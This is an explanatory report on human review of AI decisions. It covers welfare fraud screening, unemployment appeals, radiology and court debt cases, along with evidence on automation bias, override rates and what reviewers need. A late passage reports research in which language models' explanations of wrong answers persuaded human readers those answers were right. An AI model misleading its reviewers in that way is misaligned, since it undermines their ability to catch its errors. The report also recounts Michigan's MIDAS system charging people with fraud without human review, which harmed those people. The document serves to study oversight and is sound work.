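# Human review of AI decisions: what reviewers need to know, how they can challenge a recommendation, and how they are protected

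## What does a person who reviews AI decisions do?

In human review of AI decisions, software produces a recommendation about somebody's case and a person, the reviewer, then accepts, changes or rejects it. The recommendation can be a fraud score on a benefits claim, a ranking of job applicants, a suspected bleed on a brain scan or a draft ruling. The reviewer is typically a caseworker, doctor, recruiter or loan officer who once made the same decisions unaided. Laws including the European Union's now require human oversight for high-risk uses of AI.

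Reviewing an AI system's decisions is different work from making them, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into monitoring and intervening. A reviewer watches what the system does and produces, and must be able to step in when professional judgment, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to go through every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

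### One claim, from data to appeal

In Britain, someone who has just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid new claimants 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion in total. It once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment first. It now screens requests with a machine-learning model, which it describes in an official record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

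The claimant, the affected person here, supplies the data. Universal Credit's computers pass the data in real time to a model that DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances, and the model returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP built the model itself, so it is both the developer (the organisation that makes the system) and the deployer (the organisation that decides cases with it). If no fraud control picks out a request, it is approved automatically. If the model rates a request as high-risk, a DWP employee reads all the available and relevant information and approves or declines the request before DWP pays any money.

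DWP does not tell the reviewer the risk rating or that a model made the referral. It also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests, so she cannot infer from receiving a file that the model rated it high-risk. If she approves a request that the model did rate high-risk, she has overridden the model without knowing it, because an override is any decision by a reviewer that departs from the recommendation. If she declines the request, the claimant can ask again or appeal through the ordinary channel, since DWP has no special process for decisions that began with the model.

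DWP calls the employee's decision the "ultimate safeguard" and maintains that the model makes no automated decisions. That is true of refusals, but nobody looks at an unflagged request outside the random sample and other fraud checks, and a flag delays the claimant by a median of one day even when the reviewer dismisses it. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, while reviewers rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. Honest claimants are therefore more likely to face the extra delay if they are foreign, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice this. Nationality itself is apparently not the cause, according to data that DWP showed the Independent Monitoring Authority, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain (IMA, 2026). DWP said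 it would retrain the model.

DWP also uses the reviewers' decisions to measure the model's accuracy. It counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses payment, and by that measure the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding risky requests. Hiding the model's role from staff helps keep the comparison fair, but a mistaken refusal still counts as a success for the model. Few requests are rejected this way compared with the total. Staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million, according to a letter from the department's top official quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

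An appeal brings in another reviewer, and Nevada's state employment agency uses AI at that stage too. When someone contests a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing by video. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software developed by Google and deployed by the agency compares the hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and produces a recommended decision. The referee then checks the findings and the relevant sections of law.

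In March 2026, a few weeks before the planned launch, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the software needs about five minutes to produce a ruling and the human check adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, the work takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. The contract requires that state workers judge the output correct nine times in ten. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents in the file. The agency's director said his staff had fixed these faults. Nevada's own account, in NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the tool frees referees for critical analysis and legal interpretation. Referees will need to apply those skills to the tool's rulings, because a system that just meets its contract still gets one in ten wrong. A claimant who loses can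 go on to a civil court, but *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that the court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so an error that the referee signs may be hard to undo.

### When the reviewer steps in

Nevada's referee approves every ruling before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, considers this the critical time for review because a person can still intervene before the output harms anyone (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). But the reviewer has to spend time on every case, including the large majority in which the draft is fine.

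DWP saves that time by sending its staff only the flagged cases. A deployer can flag cases by risk, as DWP does, or flag those the system has difficulty with. EDPS suggests that an automated welfare system should hand over a case when, for example, income records conflict with the declared income. Someone has to build that handover into the system, because a system can register high uncertainty and still continue. Reviewers also miss any problem cases that the flagging rule misses.

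When decisions are reviewed on appeal, the affected person has to flag the problem, and must first learn that there is something to appeal. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system named MIDAS to find benefit fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts how the system sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, charged those who failed to answer with fraud, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without a human decision. A later audit put the error rate at 93 percent. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, which is still a very high error rate for reviewed decisions. The gap doesn't prove that reviewers halved the errors, because the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud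 determination.

Live monitoring suits processes that don't wait for human approval. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the example of a factory robot that works beside a human and may need a stop button. The person responsible for pressing it may have only milliseconds to act. For a university admissions tool, it might be enough that someone can disregard the output and report the fault. Reviewers of single cases act while the system is running, but oversight can also take place during design or in a later inspection, and Gaube and colleagues add layers that work on aggregate results.

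### What the reviewer is for

Policymakers who require a human reviewer seldom explain why they want one. Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, list nine possible reasons. The obvious one is to correct the AI's output. The output may be wrong, or it may be right for most people but wrong for this one. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, but the patient may be a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. An output may also be statistically accurate and still reproduce a bias that society rejects.

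A reviewer's job may also include explaining decisions. A claimant who knows why she lost can decide whether to accept the result or how to contest it. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more it involved AI, so a human explanation may make a decision easier to accept. But a reviewer who can't tell how the system reached its output can only offer a rationalisation after the fact, and even a false explanation may make the decision easier to accept.

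The argument from dignity has a strong version and a weaker one. On the strong version, letting a machine settle something important about a person treats that person as an object, and the presence of a human cures this. On the weaker version, the human matters for what she does, such as listening to the person's side and adjusting the result. Crootof and colleagues find the weaker version perhaps more palatable, and it is surely the better one, because if presence were enough, a clerk who approves recommendations without forming a judgment on them would satisfy the demands of dignity.

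Another role is to take responsibility for the decision. Reviewers can fairly do this if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise, they may be only a "liability sponge" who takes the blame. The other roles on the list are to act as a backstop when the system breaks down, to slow things down, to show that someone has done something, to keep a human in a job, and to connect users with the machine.

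What a reviewer needs depends on which of these purposes she serves. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To give honest reasons, she needs insight into how the system reached it, but no power over it. To absorb blame, she needs neither. These purposes can conflict. DWP hides the score from its employees to protect their independent judgment, which helps them correct errors, but an employee who holds up a claimant's request then can't tell the claimant why. The conflict is harder in criminal sentencing. Crootof and colleagues argue that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do, dignity and the need for reasons might still favour keeping the judge, and that anyone who then scored her on accuracy alone would count her as a defect. A reviewer can also be there to slow decisions down. A regulator could require human approval of individual trades to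 rein in high-frequency trading, and giving that reviewer a faster way to approve them would defeat the purpose.

### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues focus on one purpose of human review, which is to reduce risk. They hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets all four of their conditions.

Knowledge of the situation, which they call epistemic access, means that the reviewer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would follow. Her knowledge needn't be perfect. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R, originally built for the police, to estimate the risk of severe violence against a partner. According to EDPS, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output, and some followed it without evaluating it critically. A judge has the authority to disagree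 with a score, but that authority is little help if she doesn't know what the score means.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it for fear of scrutiny from above, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports. Those advisers lacked causal power, the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that exist only in appearance, such as a disconnected stop button.

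Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure takes it away, and so does a job too dull for any normal person to keep her mind on. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver watched a television show on her phone. US crash investigators faulted both the driver and Uber's design, which did too little to ensure that she kept watch.

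Finally, the reviewer must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrules the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that compared tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices on the discrepancies. Many employees processed notices without proper review because managers set targets for volume. EDPS reads this as a case of unfitting intentions in people who, in theory, had the power and understanding to act. It could also be read as a lack of time and power, since a clerk with a quota to meet may still want to protect claimants. In real failures, reviewers usually lack more than one thing they need, as with the Polish advisers, who also had too many cases and too little training.

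On this account, knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a responsible one with the right intentions. A reviewer who lacks any of the three is therefore not morally responsible for the risk she failed to stop, whatever her job description. The account's weak point is that it defines both knowledge and power using the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose, since using a stop button and reviewing an admissions file require different amounts of each, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The conditions are therefore useful for diagnosing why a reviewer failed, but they can't certify that one is succeeding, which requires counting outcomes.

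### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can let a bad recommendation through or overturn a good one. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or to miss what the machine misses despite evidence against it, leads to the first mistake. Even a doctor who studies a scan carefully can end up seeing what the software marked, so the bias differs from rubber-stamping. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely when a system works well, because attention is then more useful elsewhere, and that a long period without mishaps can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Reviewers overturn good recommendations when they trust a system too little or themselves too much.

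A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects, and her false-override rate is the share of right recommendations that she overturns. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, which is Nevada's contractual minimum, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 60 percent and a false-override rate of 5 percent. She corrects 60 of the 100 errors and adds 45 of her own, leaving 85 wrong decisions. If her false-override rate were 10 percent, she would add 90 errors and leave 130 wrong decisions, more than there would be without review.

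If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when the catch rate times *e* exceeds the false-override rate times (1 − *e*). For example, if a system is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of its errors will correct 6 of the 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overrides no more than 5 of the 990 correct recommendations.

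## How often do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Results vary widely. In one experiment, teachers left much of the error in a wrong mark uncorrected, even though they had a checklist that gave the right one. In a group of New York hospitals, doctors who overruled their software were right nearly nine times in ten. Few studies report both how often reviewers catch mistakes and how often they wrongly overrule the AI, so the figures need careful reading.

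### One wrong mark with two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people check a machine's work as hard as a colleague's. The researchers showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work in their subject. It had five answers and came with a list that labelled each one correct or incorrect. It also came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The researchers told a random group of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an algorithmic grading system had.

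They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, the student had four of the five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had only one right and deserved 2. The mark of 5 was off by three points either way. Each teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair mark, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who fully corrected the error had a gap of 0, and one who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

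When the mark was harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points with the colleague's label and 1.6 with the AI label, a difference of about 14 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences among the teachers, such as age, subject and how generously they normally marked, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

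The baseline is at least as worrying as the 22 percent. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague still gave marks that averaged 1.4 points from the fair one, nearly half the original error. They corrected even less of the error when the original mark was too lenient. Most of the problem had nothing to do with AI, since people who start from a number tend to stay near it. The AI label made this worse, but only in one direction.

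Goulas and colleagues suggest that the direction matters because a harsh grader seems more competent. Teachers rated the grader on five qualities, and perceived ability statistically accounted for 73 percent of the extra gap in the harsh version. This explanation is less certain than the finding itself. Teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more able.

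The result for lenient marks is also imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a 0.6-point narrowing of the gap to a 0.4-point widening, a range that includes the effect for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, they found that the AI label mattered more for harsh marks.

If the same thing happens outside schools, it is bad for affected persons, because many deployers send their reviewers mostly harsh recommendations. DWP's staff, for instance, mostly see flagged requests, and although DWP hides the model's role from them, they can still infer from a referral that something may be wrong. A single catch rate for all errors could look good even if reviewers missed most of the errors that hurt people, so a deployer should count harsh and lenient errors separately.

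The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and little or none on their older, less qualified or less confident colleagues. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, calls this "counterintuitive and concerning", but the research paper notes that the ranges of uncertainty overlap for some of these groups. This evidence is too weak to justify picking reviewers by age, but deployers shouldn't assume that the staff most confident with technology will be the best reviewers.

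The experiment can't show how often teachers reject good advice, because every suggested mark was wrong. A teacher who distrusted all of them and worked out her own would have scored perfectly. It was also a short online survey in which no real student received a mark, and the checklist made the fair mark much easier to find than it would be in a pile of essays. Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make real teachers rely more on either the AI's mark or their own judgment.

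### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Doctors also stick to an AI's output when the evidence contradicts it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas. An AI had wrongly sorted patients with a fictitious disease into two groups by their sensitivity to a treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective in patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

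Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a review in which wrong machine advice raised the number of incorrect human decisions by about a quarter.

People also reject advice that they should have followed, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Goulas and colleagues cite, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. According to the essay, roughly 75 percent of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, even when people know that the algorithm is more accurate. The essay also says that the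 aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although there was plenty of room for improvement. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, said in a talk that it involved 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, and that the AI did better than 78 percent of them on one measure of accuracy and better than 90 percent on another (*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report).

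Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen for themselves. A doctor and an AI that look at the same X-ray can both be misled by the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

Rajpurkar's talk also suggests when reviewers trust the AI too little or too much. The AI's advice helped radiologists most when they were unsure and it was confident, but made their performance worse when the AI was unsure. So a reviewer with a firm opinion is likely to disregard good advice, and one without an opinion may follow bad advice. That would explain how studies of the same profession can find both problems.

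Reviewers may reject fewer of a system's findings as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large American academic health system as it introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 percent, and the figure then levelled off. When the software found no clot, they disagreed in 2 to 3 percent of cases throughout.

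The fall from 30 to 12 percent could mean that the radiologists learned the software was usually right, or that they stopped checking as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they know what the doctor and the software each concluded, but for most patients they don't know whether there was a clot. Death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but they aren't sensitive enough to reveal a modest change in missed clots.

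Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them, and these differences lasted for years. Unless their patients were very different, some of these doctors must have been rejecting many real clots or accepting many false ones. Years of experience had no clear connection with how often they disagreed with the AI.

A high override rate also doesn't mean that a reviewer is paying attention. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist hovered over the software's alerts with the mouse. Radiologists who hovered a moderate amount accepted 91 percent of the flagged clots, while those who hovered least and those who hovered most each accepted 81 percent. The group that hovered least was probably ignoring the software and the group that hovered most was probably checking it, but their override rates were the same.

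Later scans settle few of these disagreements. Only 3.8 percent of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not detect, the radiologist and the software both found no clot in 54 percent of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

### Does a reviewer improve on the AI alone?

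*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and compares people working with an AI against people alone and the AI alone. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

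The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, participants were right 55 percent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, and together they were right 69 percent of the time. When classifying pictures of birds, participants scored 81 percent alone, the AI again scored 73, and together they reached 90. For every 100 birds, participants corrected 17 more of the AI's answers than they made wrong, but for every 100 hotel reviews they made 4 more wrong than they corrected.

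Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. That fits the results for the birds and the hotel reviews, but they did not test it. Their comparison is also demanding, because the combination has to beat whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI. In a small experiment, that higher score may be partly luck.

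Clinical studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to that summary, AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics quotes a stronger conclusion from the review, that clinicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone.

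Most of this research predates today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They draw on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Removing outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

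The estimate of the shortfall is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Many of the 420 papers are also about creating something with an AI rather than approving or rejecting its recommendation, so the analysis applies less directly to reviewers than the 2024 one. Still, nothing in it suggests that more capable AI has solved the problem.

There is less evidence on doctors who use language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a way that allowed a pooled estimate, which was too uncertain to rule out either a large loss or a very large gain. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors using the AI did not always do better than the AI did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic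 Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, found no significant difference between physicians who had the AI's help and the AI by itself, but it was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

Other reviews appear more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies up to October 2025, reports that most found benefits from human-AI teams. However, the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a study can find that doctors do better with an AI without testing whether the AI would do better alone.

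Emanuel and his co-authors conclude from this literature that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, a physician who tries to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. Two of the four have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs an AI health company, Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. All four acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from simulated cases. But their argument applies even to conscientious reviewers, who can do more harm than good when the AI's errors are rare.

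### When doctors overruled the software and were right

The best evidence for reviewers comes from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. Its radiologists used software from Aidoc to look for clots in the lungs, the same condition that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied. Researchers went back over 32,501 scans from 2021 to 2023 and published the results in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologist and the software agreed on 97.8 percent of the scans, and where they disagreed, the radiologist was right in 88.7 percent of cases (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*).

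"Right" means that specialists in chest imaging agreed with the radiologist. They reviewed every scan on which the radiologist's and the software's readings differed, and their verdict became the reference standard. This is a sensible method, but the specialists were also radiologists and may have favoured a colleague's reading if they knew which one it was.

Their verdicts also changed between the first announcement and the published paper. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* covered an earlier analysis of the same scans, which the researchers presented in December 2024. That analysis found the radiologists right in 77 percent of 708 disagreements and the software right in 23 percent. By 2026 the software's share had fallen to 11.3 percent. The radiologists were right far more often in both analyses, but because the scans were the same, the researchers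 must have changed how they classified or judged the disagreements.

The published figures imply that the radiologists corrected roughly 630 of the software's errors and wrongly overruled it about 80 times. Their false-override rate was about 0.25 percent, far below the 5 or 10 percent in the worked example above. By the same arithmetic, their review was clearly worth having.

But "right nearly nine times in ten", the figure the World Economic Forum article uses to argue for human judgment, is the share of overrides that were right, not the share of the software's mistakes that radiologists caught. It leaves out every mistake the radiologist accepted, because the specialists judged only the disagreements. If the radiologist and the software both missed a clot, the scan counted as a success. If there were 100 such shared errors, the radiologists would have caught about 86 percent of the software's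 mistakes. With 600, they would have caught about half, and the nine-in-ten figure would be the same.

The radiologists had also seen the software's output before they made their diagnoses. Some may have followed it into an error, and others may have found a clot only because the software flagged it. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who presented the findings, said this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy.

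The direction of the error mattered less here than it did for the Greek teachers. The specialists agreed with the radiologist in 89.8 percent of cases when she reported a clot that the software had missed, and in 85.6 percent when she dismissed a clot that it had flagged. About one dismissed flag in seven was therefore a real clot. Because a clot can be fatal, that is a good reason to look again before dismissing a flag.

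### What the successful reviewers had

Like the participants who classified birds, Northwell's radiologists were better than the software at an important part of the task. They found the 15 percent of confirmed clots that the software missed. General expertise is a poor substitute for this advantage. Viñas's doctors had medical degrees, but the disease was fictitious, so their training gave them no specific knowledge to check the AI's classification against. In the Greek experiment, participants with a higher degree deferred more to a harsh AI mark.

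The advantage can also disappear when the software improves. Northwell's scans date from 2021 to 2023, and its results apply to the software used on them. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3, since replaced by stronger models, put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians scored 15.9 percent on 302 of those cases. A physician who reviewed o3's diagnoses with no information of her own would be in a position closer to that of the people judging hotel reviews.

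Information that the AI lacks can help a weaker reviewer contribute. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, contextual information about the case improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. A Nevada referee who has held the hearing herself may know things that are hard to learn from a transcript. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary can check whether it is coherent, but she has little chance of noticing what it left out. Even reviewers with enough information don't always correct the AI's mistakes. The Greek teachers had everything they needed to work out the fair mark, and many of them stayed close to the wrong one.

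Some errors are also much easier to see than others. A clot shows up on a scan as a dark patch in a bright blood vessel. When the software flags a possible clot, it marks the place, so the radiologist can look there and decide whether it is one. A clot the software misses is harder to find among hundreds of images, but a radiologist who reads the whole scan anyway has a fair chance of seeing it.

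Viñas's doctors had a harder problem, because they could not tell from any single patient that the treatment was useless. They had to compare the recovery rates of patients who received it and patients who did not. A reviewer who decides one case at a time, as DWP's employees do, may never make such a comparison.

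## What information does a reviewer need to check a recommendation?

A reviewer needs to know the case, the system that made the recommendation, and the consequences of each choice she could make. Debt cases in Los Angeles illustrate all three needs. A creditor can request a default judgment when the person it sued doesn't respond, and only 6 percent of people sued over debts in the county's Superior Court respond. The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, and staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

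*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts to collect them. The court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of the cases, for example because the claim was too old. It should have awarded less in 10 percent, and in 32 percent it should have required the company to correct its papers before granting judgment. The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to design an AI assistant that would help staff find such defects.

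### The case

A reviewer needs the records behind a recommendation to check it. In these cases, a debt buyer has four years from the last payment to sue. If an AI system reports that the debtor last paid in December 2022 and that the claim is in time, a reviewer without the file can check the arithmetic but not the payment date. To check the date, she needs the complaint, in which the debt buyer states it, and the sworn declaration, which should contain evidence for it.

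A reviewer also needs to know which documents a file should contain, because it is hard to notice a missing document by reading the ones that are there. The court rejected none of the 92 requests that the researchers sampled, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. In a later experiment, law students with a checklist and no AI rejected 8 of 11 claims with such defects. They also had up to ten minutes per case, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference.

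A reviewer also needs to know what evidence the AI did not see. The files average 55 pages, and for each requirement the Los Angeles assistant retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that look most relevant. A contradictory date on a page it did not retrieve would not affect the recommendation. The researchers rarely saw the software miss a relevant page during development, but a reviewer who knows how it selects pages knows where to look when something seems wrong. Some evidence is never in the file. If the debtor has already paid, or the company has sued the wrong person, the proof may be among her papers at home, and neither the AI nor the reviewer will see it unless somebody asks for it.

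### The system

Even with the whole file, a reviewer needs to know where the assistant is most likely to be wrong so that she can decide what to check in her four minutes. In the researchers' test, the assistant by itself was right about the sworn declaration 98 percent of the time, but about the last payment and the time limit only 87 percent of the time. A reviewer who knows this can check the date first, instead of checking everything equally or relying on an impression of the tool formed from the errors she happened to notice.

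A reviewer can also use error rates by type of case to judge when she is likely to do better than the AI. In an August 2026 study of medical diagnosis, the AI outperformed people when the signs of disease were subtle, and people outperformed the AI when images had atypical features or unrelated artefacts, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. This breakdown is more useful to a doctor than a single accuracy figure because she can see whether an image has an artefact.

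An error rate applies only to the use and the version for which it was measured. The Basque risk tool was built for the police, so figures from police work might not hold in a courtroom. The American radiologists who came to reject fewer flagged clots had adjusted to the software they were using. If a developer changes the software, reviewers will trust it as much as the old version unless someone tells them what changed. Reviewers can act on a known failure more easily than on an error rate. A Nevada referee who has heard that the appeals tool sometimes cited the wrong state law will look up the citation.

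Reviewers also need error rates by group, because they can't see a pattern in a single file. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted information relevant to the task. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate. If they had known how often the system erred for women and for men, and in which direction, they would at least have known which recommendations to doubt.

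In Los Angeles, the researchers produced such figures by replacing the defendants' names in 155 case files with names that suggest a different race or gender. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. The test covered only names, and Worledge and colleagues note that addresses or transaction patterns could still introduce bias.

Some reviewers would rather not know how an AI reached its recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, helped by an AI that predicted who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. If a deployer puts uncomfortable facts about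 a system behind an optional link, some reviewers will probably not click on it.

### The consequences

A reviewer needs to know the consequences of each choice to decide how sure she must be. In Los Angeles, the court should reject a company's claim outright if it was filed too late, award less if the amount is inflated, and return the claim for correction if the debtor's address is unsupported. If the court grants the company's request, the debtor may lose part of her wages.

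Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *q* that a claim is invalid. Granting an invalid claim does harm *A*, and refusing a valid one does harm *R*. Refusing is better when *qA* is greater than (1 − *q*)*R*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *R*/(*A* + *R*). If the two harms are equal, she should refuse only when the claim is more likely invalid than valid. But suppose wrongly granting a claim is four times as harmful, because the debtor loses wages, whereas after a wrongful refusal the company only has to file again. Then she should refuse whenever *q* is above 20 percent. A 30 percent chance that the claim is invalid would justify refusing it in the second case but not the first. Reviewers won't do this calculation for every file, but they need to know how bad each mistake would be to have a basis for choosing.

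A reviewer also needs to know whether anyone will look at the case after her. If nobody will, any mistake she makes will be much harder to correct.

### Why a reason is not a check

To check a recommendation, a reviewer needs something that will turn out differently if the recommendation is wrong. For example, if the AI cites a page for the date of the last payment, the reviewer can open the page and see whether the date is there. A language model can also supply a written reason with every recommendation, but a well-written reason may look just as good when the recommendation is wrong.

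Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the explanations language models give for their own outputs are not really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced the output. They can still be persuasive. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that when language models were prompted to explain incorrect answers, their explanations made those answers look right to human readers. The models often reframed the question or picked details that favoured the wrong answer. Today's models are wrong less often, but they also write better.

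*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how such reasons affect people judging real cases. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. They asked 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners) to decide which of 48 entries to a global health challenge should advance to the next stage. The evaluators worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the same recommendation plus reasons. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions.

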